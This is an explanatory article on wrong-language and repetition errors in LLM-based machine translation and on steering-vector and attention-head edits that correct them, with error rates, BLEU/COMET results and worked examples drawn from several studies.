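# Steering vectors and neuron edits for correcting a language model's output language, and their effect on translation quality

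## What are wrong-language and repetition errors, and how are they measured?

A large language model continues a text one small piece at a time. If the text contains a sentence, the name of a second language and a colon, the model will usually continue with a translation, although its developers did not build it for that job. Most of these translations are usable. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied two kinds of error, output in the wrong language and repetition, and tried to correct both by intervening in the model while it runs, without retraining it.

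A language mismatch is an output that is not in the requested language. For example, a user might ask for a German translation of "The library closes at six on Fridays", which would be "Die Bibliothek schließt freitags um sechs." A model that makes this error might instead produce "The library shuts at six every Friday", which is fluent and accurate but useless to someone who needs German. In a repetition error, the output starts correctly but then repeats itself, as in "Die Bibliothek schließt freitags um sechs, um sechs, um sechs, um sechs", until the software cuts the text off.

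Models can produce wrong-language output in any task, not only translation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) call this broader problem language confusion. The unintended language may appear in a whole reply, a line or a single word.

The zero-shot prompt in the translation study contains only "English:" and the source sentence, followed by "German:" on a new line. The one-shot prompt adds one translated sentence pair above this in the same layout, which is enough to make language mismatch rare. Wang and colleagues therefore used zero-shot prompts to study mismatch and one-shot prompts to study repetition separately from mismatch.

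### The parts of the model that an edit touches

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and a stack of layers updates that list in turn. LLaMA2-7B, the model in the translation study, has 32 layers. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. In the notation of Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, simplified a little, each layer does this:

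h(new) = h(old) + A + F

The term A comes from the attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state. LLaMA2-7B has 32 of them in each layer, 1,024 in all. The term F comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, which is a weighted sum over many small units called neurons:

F = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here v is a neuron's output direction, which is fixed after training, and m is its activation, which depends on the text so far. Llama3-8B, a later model in the same family, has 14,336 neurons in each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

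A steering vector v is a list of numbers added to a model's hidden state h at some layer during generation, giving h + γv, where γ sets the strength. The vector stays the same whatever the sentence is about. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) illustrates one simple way to make such a vector, which is to subtract the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love".

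An activation edit changes m instead. The editor sets the activations of a few neurons to zero or doubles them, and the model computes everything else as usual. Fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its stored weights, often millions of them. The two methods can overlap, because a neuron contributes m times v, and v is a weight. Doubling m for every token therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling v once. In practice, the methods differ in scale, since an activation edit can change five neurons without any training, while fine-tuning changes much of the model.

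### Counting the two errors

The language mismatch ratio is the number of outputs in the wrong language divided by the total number of outputs. Wang and colleagues identified the language of each output with the Polyglot toolkit. For the repetition ratio, they counted an output only if it reached the limit of 400 new tokens and some substring recurred until the end. This strict test excludes translations that repeat themselves twice and then finish, as well as long ones that reach the limit without looping.

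Language identifiers also make mistakes, especially on short text, so Marchisio and colleagues use fastText only on lines of more than four words. A correct German translation followed by an English explanation can be classified as either German or English. Error rates from studies that use different identifiers are only roughly comparable.

An output can pass both tests and still be a bad translation, so the study also scored quality with BLEU and COMET. BLEU compares a candidate with a human reference translation and counts shared word sequences. For sequences of one, two, three and four words it takes the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄), then computes

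BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference. Scores usually run from 0 to 100. Take "The library closes at six on Fridays" as the reference this time, for a translation out of German, and ignore capital letters. Two candidates, each seven words long like the reference, come out as follows.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
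| On Fridays the library shuts at six | 6/7 | 3/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| The library opens at six on Fridays | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 48.9 |

The first candidate is correct but scores 0, while the second, which wrongly sends the reader to a locked door, scores 49. Real evaluations reduce this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set, so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero, but the metric still favors wording that matches the reference.

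COMET is a family of neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. The version in the translation study reads the source sentence, the candidate and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. It would probably score the first candidate higher, as a human rater would. According to *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), COMET may give a high score to a Russian translation when the request was for Ukrainian, which is one reason to count wrong-language outputs separately.

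### How common the errors are

Wang and colleagues took their test sentences from the 2023 round of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. LLaMA2-7B, unedited, made the two errors at these rates:

| Direction | Test sentences | Language mismatch, zero-shot | Repetition, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 557 | 45.2% | 1.4% |
| English to Chinese | 2,074 | 32.7% | 1.5% |
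| Chinese to English | 1,976 | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| German to English | 549 | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The model missed the target language in a third to almost half of all cases when translating out of English, but rarely when translating into English. Outputs with either error scored much lower on BLEU than clean ones. Other wordings of the prompt moved the English-to-Chinese mismatch rate both up and down. The low rates are based on few errors. The one-shot test paired each sentence with several examples, which gave 2,745 outputs for German to English, so the 0.2% repetition rate is about five outputs. The 2.2% mismatch rate in the same direction comes to twelve sentences.

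LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023. The closest recent counterpart to these figures comes from *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026), which tested 12 open-weight models on 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs, some with scarce training data, such as Khmer to English. One of its prompts is nearly identical to the bare one above, and another asks the model to translate and output only the target text. The table shows, for eight of the models, the share of outputs that fastText identified as the wrong language with at least 60% confidence.

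| Model | Bare prompt | "Only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.2% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, chat mode | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Tower-Plus 72B (tuned for translation) | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.7% | 0.5% |

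The Gemma figure probably overstates the problem. With the bare prompt, 97% of that model's outputs included explanatory text, and a long explanation in English can cause the language identifier to misclassify an output even when it begins with a good translation. Still, several models from 2024 and 2025 make errors with a bare prompt, while the Qwen3 models rarely do with either prompt. The table omits the closed models that lead the field in late 2026.

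Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do not consistently make more or fewer language errors than other models. The Thinking versions of Qwen3 made slightly fewer than the Instruct versions, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made more with its reasoning mode on. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports that 1.9% of its output was in the wrong language in reasoning mode, against 0.4% in chat mode, with the stricter prompt in both cases.

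Comparable rates for repetition are harder to find. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) lists repeated characters and phrases among the invalid outputs that language models produce when translating, but gives no rate for them. It does report language failures by the model LlaMAX on 99.9% of sentences translated from English to Turkish.

### Wrong-language output outside translation

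The standard yardstick for the wider fault is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues built in 2024. It covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting, with 2,600 prompts, a question arrives in some language and the answer should come back in the same one. In the cross-lingual setting, with 4,500 prompts, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language, which is nearer to what happens in translation. The main score is the line-level pass rate:

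line-level pass rate = responses in which every line is in the right language ÷ all responses

The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is in the correct language. For translations that fit on one line, it equals one minus the language mismatch ratio, provided both metrics use the same language identifier. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing responses that contain no stray foreign words.

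The instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B passed 48.3% of the time in the monolingual setting and 38.4% in the cross-lingual one. Llama 3 70B did no better, at 46.0% and 30.3%, and never answered a Korean prompt wholly in Korean. Llama 3.1 70B, released the same year as Llama 3, reached 99.0% and 81.4%, and GPT-4o reached 98.9% and 92.4%. Ordinary training can therefore remove most of the fault in the monolingual setting, and by mid-2024 it had done so for several model families. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later applied the line-level score to six small models, with four worked examples in the prompt. The language pairs that caused trouble varied a good deal between models, though less within a family.

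High averages can also hide sudden failures. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight models mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty, and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in Bengali 98.1% of the time on easy Bengali problems, but only 0.5% of the time at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% on the harder problems, presumably because it had moved to a language it handles better. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% with the same switch. Qwen3 30B Thinking answered in the requested language at least 90% of the time in every language and at every level of difficulty, although its written reasoning on the Arabic problems was never in Arabic.

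Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that large open models overwhelmingly reason in English even when they answer in the target language. Sometimes models fail to translate the result of that reasoning into the target language. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) describes Qwen3 reasoning models that reach "green" on a German problem but don't translate it into "grün".

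Foreign text in the prompt can also cause wrong-language errors. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), a Hindi distractor made Llama-3.1-8B switch to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58.2% of its answers to trivia questions. Four other small models did so in 1.2% or fewer of their answers. In *OLA* (2026), models given prompts that mixed Korean and English sometimes switched mid-response to a language not in the prompt, such as Chinese.

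### Where the model settles on a language

In LLaMA2-7B, nearly all of these errors occurred in translation from English. One explanation from interpretability research is that many such models represent meaning in a form close to English and switch to the requested language only in their final layers.

The usual tool is the logit lens, which takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the last hidden state into a token. This shows which word the state is closest to at that depth. Schut and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-70B as the model continued a French sentence about a boat. The English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared several layers before their French equivalents. Grammatical words such as "du" did not pass through English in this way. Across 720 generated sentences per model, the share of Mandarin words that passed through English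 was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four, so the tendency to pass through English seems to come at least partly from the mix of training data.

Nie and colleagues connected this to the errors themselves. They used a refined version of the lens on Llama3-8B to record the ten likeliest tokens at every layer, for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both correct and faulty answers. In correct answers, target-language tokens overtook English in the last few layers, but in faulty ones they never caught up. The researchers then replaced the token where each answer first slipped into the wrong language with the one chosen by a sister model that had extra multilingual training. This raised the average line-level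 pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. That single token therefore decides a large part of the outcome, though the sister model scored 96.8% on its own.

Researchers disagree about whether hidden states that resemble English words show that the model is working in English. A hidden state close to the word "water" may encode the idea of water and be closest to that word only because the vocabulary is mostly English. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on single tokens pointed to a language-neutral space of concepts, but their steering experiment is evidence against one. Vectors built from English text pushed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin output towards a chosen topic more reliably than vectors built from text in the output language. If the space were neutral, the two should have worked about equally well. The dispute matters less for correcting wrong-language answers, because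 on either account the model can have the meaning right and still fail to switch to the output language in its late layers.

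## How is a translation vector built, and what does adding it do?

If a model has the right meaning in its middle layers but fails to switch to the requested language, strengthening its internal signal of what the task is might help. Example translations in the prompt do this, and a single example is enough to make language mismatch rare in LLaMA2-7B. A translation vector is an attempt to get the same benefit without the example. To build one, researchers run the model on prompts full of translated sentences and average the outputs of certain attention heads. They then add this average to the model's hidden state when it processes a prompt with no examples.

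### Function vectors

The method comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which studies small tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital or translating an English word into French. A function vector makes a model carry out one such task, somewhat as a function call in a program starts a procedure stored elsewhere.

In a crude first attempt, they prompted the model GPT-J with lists of pairs of opposites, each ending with a new word, and averaged the hidden state at the last token across prompts. They then added this average to the hidden state for a prompt that contained a word and no examples. GPT-J gave the opposite 24.3% of the time when they added the average at layer 12. The hidden state therefore contains some information about the task, but it is mixed with all the other information the model holds at that point.

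To get a cleaner vector, the researchers looked for the attention heads that put the record there. They used causal mediation analysis, which means changing one component of a system and measuring how much the final output changes. This requires two versions of each prompt. The clean version might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short". The shuffled version pairs "hot" with "short" and "tall" with "cold", which keeps the layout and vocabulary but removes the rule. The researchers then replace a head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average output on clean prompts. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head was supplying something about the rule.

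The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that do this best, 10 heads in GPT-J and 20 in Llama 2 7B. Adding it about a third of the way through GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. Adding the averaged hidden state at the same depth raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the questions each model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector can activate.

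Translation worked, though less well than some other tasks. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J translated 44.7% of single words correctly. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what the word "sky" means, it wrote "the heavens" without the vector and "ciel" with it. In that sentence frame, the right French word appeared within five tokens 51.2% of the time, but in another frame ("When I think of x, I usually") it did so only 19.0% of the time. Without the vector, both figures were zero. Sometimes the model kept writing in French after translating the word, so the vector evidently encoded the output language as well as the task, even though it was built only from single-word examples.

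The vector's limits are clearer on a harder version of the task, in which Todd and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a list of words and had it translate the last one into French. The model succeeded 84% of the time with ten examples in the prompt, but only 13% of the time when the vector replaced the examples. When the task was to put the last verb on a list into the past tense, it succeeded 98% of the time with ten examples and 93% with the vector.

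The vector seems to trigger translation in the later layers rather than simply make French words more likely. When the researchers converted the English-to-French vector directly into token probabilities, the top tokens were nonsense, not French vocabulary. Function vectors also lost nearly all their effect when added in roughly the last third of the layers, whereas a plain boost to certain words should work at any depth. Accuracy can miss part of the vector's effect. For "wolf", GPT-J gave a wrong answer even with the vector, but the first piece of "loup" had become much more likely. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), a later study of word translation in Llama-3.2-3B, captures such changes by recording how far the vector moves the correct token up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

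### From single words to sentences

Wang and colleagues applied this procedure to whole sentences in LLaMA2-7B. They took the sentences for building the vectors from the 2022 round of WMT, the year before the round that supplied the test sentences. For each translation direction, they went through these steps:

1. They built prompts with ten translated sentence pairs followed by a new source sentence, ran the model on them, and averaged the output of each head over all the prompts.
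2. They made a copy of each prompt in which every example had the wrong target sentence.
3. They ran the model on the mismatched copy and noted the probability it gave to the correct translation of the new sentence.
4. They ran the copy again with one head's output replaced by that head's average from the first step, and noted the probability again.
5. They subtracted the first probability from the second. The difference is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of that head on that prompt.
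6. They averaged the difference over all the prompts, which gives the head's average indirect effect (AIE).

Let a be the output of a head, ā its average over the clean prompts, and q a mismatched prompt. Then

CIE(head, q) = P(correct translation | q, with a replaced by ā) − P(correct translation | q)

AIE(head) = the average of CIE(head, q) over all q

Here is an invented example with three heads and two mismatched prompts. The middle columns give the probability of the correct translation.

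| Run | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head replaced | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Head A replaced | 0.30 | 0.36 | (0.20 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.18 |
| Head B replaced | 0.11 | 0.19 | (0.01 − 0.01) / 2 = 0 |
| Head C replaced | 0.16 | 0.30 | (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08 |

Heads A and C matter here and head B does not. The translation vector V is the sum of the average outputs of the selected heads:

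V = ā(A) + ā(C)

If hidden states had only three numbers, and the average outputs were (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0.3, 0.0) for C, then V would be their sum, (0.5, 0.1, 0.1). Adding V to a hidden state of (1.0, 0.5, −0.3) gives (1.5, 0.6, −0.2), which the remaining layers then process.

Real effects are smaller than these. In the work on function vectors, the most influential head in Llama 2 7B had an average indirect effect of about 0.047, meaning that restoring its output raised the probability of the right answer by less than five percentage points on average. For translation, too, a few of the 1,024 heads had clearly larger effects than the rest. Wang and colleagues kept the top 32, the number of heads in one layer, and added their sum at layer 11, which Todd and colleagues had used for the same model. They added the vector without rescaling it, so its strength γ was 1.

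The design of the mismatched prompts affects which heads score well. In a mismatched English-to-German prompt, the ten target sentences are wrong translations, but they are still in German and still follow the label "German:". A head that only made the model write German would have little to restore, because the prompt already shows that the output should be German. The score should therefore favor heads that make the model match the meaning of the source. *Translation Heads* (2026) later separated these two functions and found that largely different heads perform them. However, a head's average output contains everything the head carries on clean prompts, which may include the language, so only a test can show whether the vector corrects wrong-language output.

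### What the 32-head vector did

Adding the vector does correct most of it. The next table gives the results for the unedited model and the model with the vector. The study reports changes as percentages of the starting values, so the "after" rates and scores are calculated from those percentages.

| Direction | Mismatch, zero-shot | BLEU, zero-shot | Repetition, one-shot | BLEU, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
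| English to German | 45.2% → 3.4% | 12.6 → 12.5 | 1.4% → 8.3% | 25.0 → 15.2 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% → 9.8% | 16.3 → 19.3 | 1.5% → 3.8% | 27.8 → 23.5 |
| Chinese to English | 4.9% → 1.3% | 17.1 → 10.7 | 0.4% → 2.0% | 18.9 → 14.5 |
| German to English | 2.2% → 0.5% | 35.3 → 23.4 | 0.2% → 1.5% | 36.5 → 24.3 |

Adding the vector reduced language mismatch by between 70% and 92%. In English to German, the number of outputs in the wrong language fell from 252 of 557 to 19. In German to English, it fell from twelve to three, a 75% reduction but a difference of only nine sentences.

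The vector also did a lot of damage to translation quality. In English to German, the model now nearly always wrote German, but BLEU did not rise. Before the edit, outputs with neither error had scored 21.9. If the vector had only turned wrong-language outputs into ordinary translations, the score for the whole set should have risen most of the way from 12.6 to 21.9. Few outputs had been in the wrong language when translating into English, yet the vector cut BLEU there by about a third, so it must have changed many translations that were already in English. Only English to Chinese improved, by three points.

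The one-shot results isolate the harm the vector does, because they leave it little mismatch to fix. BLEU fell in every direction, by 15% to 39%, and COMET fell by 2% to 11%. Repetition errors rose in every direction, by 162% to 728%, but these percentages are so large because the starting rates were low. The 728% increase, in German to English, was from five outputs to about 41 out of 2,745. The increase in English to German was serious in absolute terms too, from about 47 outputs to about 277 out of 3,342, which means one translation in twelve repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

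Wang and colleagues do not explain why the vector causes loops. The vector may keep pushing the model to translate after the sentence is finished. In their setup, a translation ends when the model produces a line break, and this continued push may prevent it from producing one. Todd and colleagues give an example that looks similar. With the English-to-French vector applied at every new token, GPT-J translated "link" as "lien" and then continued in French with a clause calling "lien" a synonym of "lien". This is only one example, and neither study tested the explanation.

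### Keeping only the heads that every direction shares

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the 32 heads recognized the task and the target language, while others did work that was specific to one language pair or unrelated to the error. They reasoned that the heads that recognized the task and target language should be the same for every language pair, so comparing translation directions would identify them.

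Wang and colleagues first checked whether heads found for one translation direction also help in others. They built vectors for the other three directions using the top 12 heads for English to German, and compared them with vectors built from 12 random heads. In all three directions, the English-to-German heads reduced mismatch and raised COMET far more than the random heads did. The paper gives these results only as a bar chart. This comparison rules out the possibility that any 12 heads would work, but it does not test the shared heads, because the researchers had not yet selected them.

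To select them, they ranked the heads separately in each of the four directions and kept only those that made the top 100 every time. Twelve heads passed. If the four rankings had been unrelated, the expected number would have been

1,024 × (100 / 1,024)⁴ ≈ 0.09

so chance cannot account for twelve. The overlap could still have a duller explanation than a translation mechanism. Todd and colleagues found that much the same heads mattered in GPT-J across tasks as different as capitalizing words and naming capitals, so some of the twelve may simply pass on whatever task a set of examples demonstrates. Comparing translation directions with one another cannot separate those heads from heads that serve translation alone. That would take a comparison with other tasks.

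Later work on other models supports the claim that translation directions share heads. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) measured indirect effects in Llama-3.1-8B and an Aya model, and found that the top heads were largely the same across language pairs. Whether a head made correct or incorrect translations more likely was also nearly always the same across pairs. The heads specific to translation were in layers 13 and 14 of the Llama model and layers 15 to 20 of the Aya model, and they did more than help the model write fluent text in the target language.

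The twelve shared heads in LLaMA2-7B are probably in layers 9 to 16. The published list gives each head as a pair of numbers and labels the second as the layer, which would spread the heads from layer 1 to layer 31. The labels are most likely swapped, because the first numbers all fall between 9 and 16 and the same appendix material places the important heads in the middle of the model. Anyone reusing the list would need to confirm this first.

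Wang and colleagues built two edits from these twelve heads. The first, the shared-head translation vector, is the sum of the heads' average outputs. They call it MTV-I (the 32-head version is MTV) and add it at layer 11, as before. Every translation direction uses the same heads, but the averages come from each direction's own prompts, so the vector for translating into German differs from the one for translating into Chinese.

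The second edit, MTV-I-D, uses the same vector but divides it by twelve and adds one part at each of the twelve heads. If nₗ is the number of shared heads in layer l, each layer receives

h(new) = h + (nₗ / 12) × V

on top of what it would normally compute. The total is still V, but it arrives gradually. On the likely reading of the list, layers 9, 10 and 11 contain four of the twelve heads, so a third of the vector is in place by layer 11 and the whole of it only at layer 16. With MTV-I, the model receives the full sum at layer 11, although eight of the twelve heads do their work after that point.

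Todd and colleagues had tried something close to this in GPT-J. They added each head's own average output at that head's layer, whereas MTV-I-D gives every head an equal share of the total. When the prompt had no examples, spreading the vector out made little difference for most of their six tasks, but it made English-to-French results worse. There was therefore no strong reason to expect it to help with sentences.

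### Results for the shared heads

It did help. The table gives zero-shot mismatch followed by BLEU for each version of the edit, again converted into absolute values.

| Direction | Unedited | 32 heads (MTV) | 12 shared heads (MTV-I) | Divided among the 12 (MTV-I-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 45.2%, 12.6 | 3.4%, 12.5 | 9.0%, 19.4 | 6.3%, 22.3 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7%, 16.3 | 9.8%, 19.3 | 10.7%, 19.5 | 9.8%, 20.4 |
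| Chinese to English | 4.9%, 17.1 | 1.3%, 10.7 | 2.2%, 13.6 | 2.2%, 14.7 |
| German to English | 2.2%, 35.3 | 0.5%, 23.4 | 0.9%, 33.6 | 1.5%, 35.2 |

MTV-I-D has the best BLEU score of the three edits in every row. Compared with the unedited model, it changed BLEU by +76.8% in English to German, +24.6% in English to Chinese, −0.5% in German to English and −14.1% in Chinese to English. COMET rose by 16.0% and 8.8% in the two directions out of English and hardly changed in the other two. The edit worked best in English to German, where it reduced mismatched outputs from 252 to 35 and raised BLEU for the whole test set slightly above the unedited model's score on its error-free outputs. In German to English it had almost no effect, correcting a net four sentences out of 549.

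The table that introduces the refined vectors in the study's main text has a labeling error. Its zero-shot rows pair the unedited scores for Chinese to English with the changes for English to German, so MTV-I-D appears to raise BLEU by 76.8% in the direction where it actually did the most harm. The appendix and a later table of overall results have the correct pairing. Two appendix tables are also inconsistent about COMET in German to English, with one listing a 5.53% fall for the 32-head vector and the other listing the same fall for the shared-head vector.

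The improvement from MTV to MTV-I could mean that the intersection filtered out irrelevant heads, as Wang and colleagues believe, or that the vector became weaker. MTV-I sums 12 heads instead of 32, and a sum of fewer terms is usually a shorter vector. Adding a shorter vector would be expected to fix fewer errors and do less damage, and in all four directions both mismatch and BLEU were higher with MTV-I than with MTV. Adding the 32-head vector at reduced strength, and comparing the 12 shared heads with the top 12 heads of each direction, would help separate the two explanations, but the study reports neither test. The change from MTV-I to MTV-I-D does not have this problem, because the total added is the same. With that change, BLEU rose in every direction, while mismatch rose only in German to English, by three sentences.

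The results also don't show whether the refinement fixed the other side effect, repetition. The one-shot figures for LLaMA2-7B cover the 32-head vector and several neuron edits, but not MTV-I or MTV-I-D. Repetition rose up to eightfold with the original vector, and it may have risen with the refined ones too. This matters to anyone who wants to leave the edit on for all prompts, including those that contain an example.

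The remaining losses are in translation into English, and Wang and colleagues describe them as unavoidable with any edit to the translation heads. They suggest that LLaMA2, which learned mostly from English text, may use English to represent general concepts as well as to produce output. A vector meant to signal "translate into English" would then disturb other processing too. This fits the logit-lens evidence that such models pass through English-like states in their middle layers, where the vector is added.

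The explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not account for the difference between the two source languages. Both directions translate into English, yet MTV-I-D lowered BLEU by 14.1% for translations from Chinese and by 0.5% for those from German. The small room for improvement explains part of the pattern. Outputs in the correct language had scored 17.6 from Chinese and 35.7 from German, against 17.1 and 35.3 for all outputs, so correcting every wrong-language output could have added only about half a point. Any harm the vector did to other translations would therefore show up as a net loss. It is also not certain how much worse the translations from Chinese became, because their COMET score rose by 0.4% while BLEU fell.

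## Can the output language be steered separately from the meaning?

Wang and colleagues' vectors corrected most wrong-language outputs, but they also changed translations that were already good. One possible reason is that a single vector carries two signals, one for the output language and one for the content. If different attention heads supply these signals, an edit could strengthen the language signal without changing the content signal. *Translation Heads*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests whether the two signals can be separated when models translate whole sentences.

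### Finding the two groups of heads

The researchers start from prompts with five translated sentence pairs and a new source sentence. The prompts have no instruction, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. They then make two corrupted copies of each prompt. One copy keeps the translations accurate but puts them in a mixture of languages, which hides the target language. The other copy pairs each source sentence with an unrelated sentence in the correct language, which hides the fact that the task is translation. Here is an invented case with two examples:

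| Version | "The library closes at six" | "The train is late" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Die Bibliothek schließt um sechs | Der Zug hat Verspätung |
| Mixed languages | La bibliothèque ferme à six heures | Il treno è in ritardo |
| Unrelated sentences | Der Hund schläft | Ich trinke Kaffee |

As in earlier work, the researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, put back one head's output from the clean prompt, and see how much this helps:

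Δ(head) = log P(correct token | corrupted prompt, head restored) − log P(correct token | corrupted prompt)

Because the score uses logarithms, a rise from 1% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. Heads that score well on the mixed-language prompts are language heads, and those that score well on the prompts with unrelated sentences are translation heads, which carry the information that the output should mean the same as the source.

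The correct token could be any token in the translation, and most are uninformative. After "Die Bibliothek schließt", the next word will almost certainly be German whatever the examples looked like. The researchers therefore feed the model the start of the reference translation and measure at the position where the clean and corrupted prompts lead to the most different predictions. Their measure of difference is the KL divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

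D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. Suppose the first word can only be "Die" or "The". The clean prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the mixed-language prompt gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If, three words later, the clean prompt gives two candidates 0.9 and 0.1 and the mixed-language prompt gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is only about 0.04, so the first word is the better place to measure.

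The token position used to choose language heads made little difference in some models. Always using the first token picked out the same top two heads in Gemma-3 4B, and Gemma-3 12B translated about equally well whichever position was used. Smaller models were more sensitive to the choice.

The main experiments covered ten models without chat training: five from the Gemma-3 family, three from Qwen3 and two from Llama 3.2. They tested translation from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and back, for 20 directions in total. The sentences came from FLORES-200, a set of parallel texts in about 200 languages. The researchers used its dev portion to find heads and held out its devtest portion to score translations.

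In Gemma-3 12B, only 5 to 10 attention heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in every translation direction. In the Qwen3 models, a single head stood out for choosing French, Chinese or Arabic. Almost none stood out for Swahili, which those models struggle to write.

The researchers compared the top 5% of heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. It was 0.13 for Gemma-3 12B and usually below 0.2 elsewhere. For two groups of 50 heads, 0.13 means that 11 or 12 appear in both. Two random groups of 50 from a thousand heads would share two or three, so the groups are mostly separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

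### Steering with one group or both

For the steering test, the researchers removed the examples and gave the model a prompt that named neither the task nor the target language. During generation they added the average outputs that the selected heads had produced on clean prompts. With 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads, Gemma-3 12B translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction and no vector. With either group alone, quality was much worse. Three of the published outputs for English to French show how:

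| Source sentence | Translation heads only | Language heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain began a naval blockade of Germany | Good translation, in French | "Vrai" ("True") |
| Hu promised to cut carbon emissions | Good translation, in Chinese | Good translation, in French |
| Hu set no figure for the cuts | Good translation, in Chinese | Good translation, in French |

The translation heads preserved the meaning but did not determine the output language. Both outputs in Chinese come from sentences about China's emissions, so the topic may have influenced the language. The language heads reliably produced French, and in two of the three cases the output was also a translation. Their averages come from prompts full of translations, so they may encode some of the translation task as well as the language.

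A vector can only draw out ability the model already has. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B averages 37.5 BLEU, while Gemma-3 270M, the smallest model, averages 12.2. On MetricX-24, a neural metric where lower is better, they score 4.1 and 13.6. Adding examples to the prompts used to build the vectors helped about as much as adding them to an ordinary prompt, except that quality dropped slightly when there were many examples.

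The strength of the vector, γ, also matters. In tests on Gemma-3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, values between 0.5 and 3 worked best, negative values were extremely disruptive, and very large ones could break the model. The best strength was higher when fewer heads were steered, so a strength chosen for one set of heads may be wrong for a larger or smaller set.

These experiments all restore translation under a prompt that doesn't ask for it. Matching the quality of an explicit instruction shows that the vectors contain the task, but a user who can write the instruction gains nothing from them. Correcting errors under a normal prompt is a different problem, because the model already follows the instruction for many sentences, and an edit has to fix the others without making those worse.

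### Disabling the heads

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, putting an explicit instruction in the prompt and disabling some heads. This setup is closer to ordinary use and tests whether the model depends on those heads. Disabling as few as 1% of them lowered translation quality substantially, far more than disabling the same share of randomly chosen heads.

In translation out of English, the language heads mattered most. With 1% of them disabled, Gemma-3 12B could no longer stay in the target language, and quality collapsed. One output started in French, switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono" and finished in English. Another began "Il y a des milliers d'années, un homme appelé Aristarchus" and then copied the rest of the English source. Disabling translation heads caused a more gradual decline. The model often repeated the source or translated it poorly, as in a French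 sentence about the aims of science that left out the scientific method.

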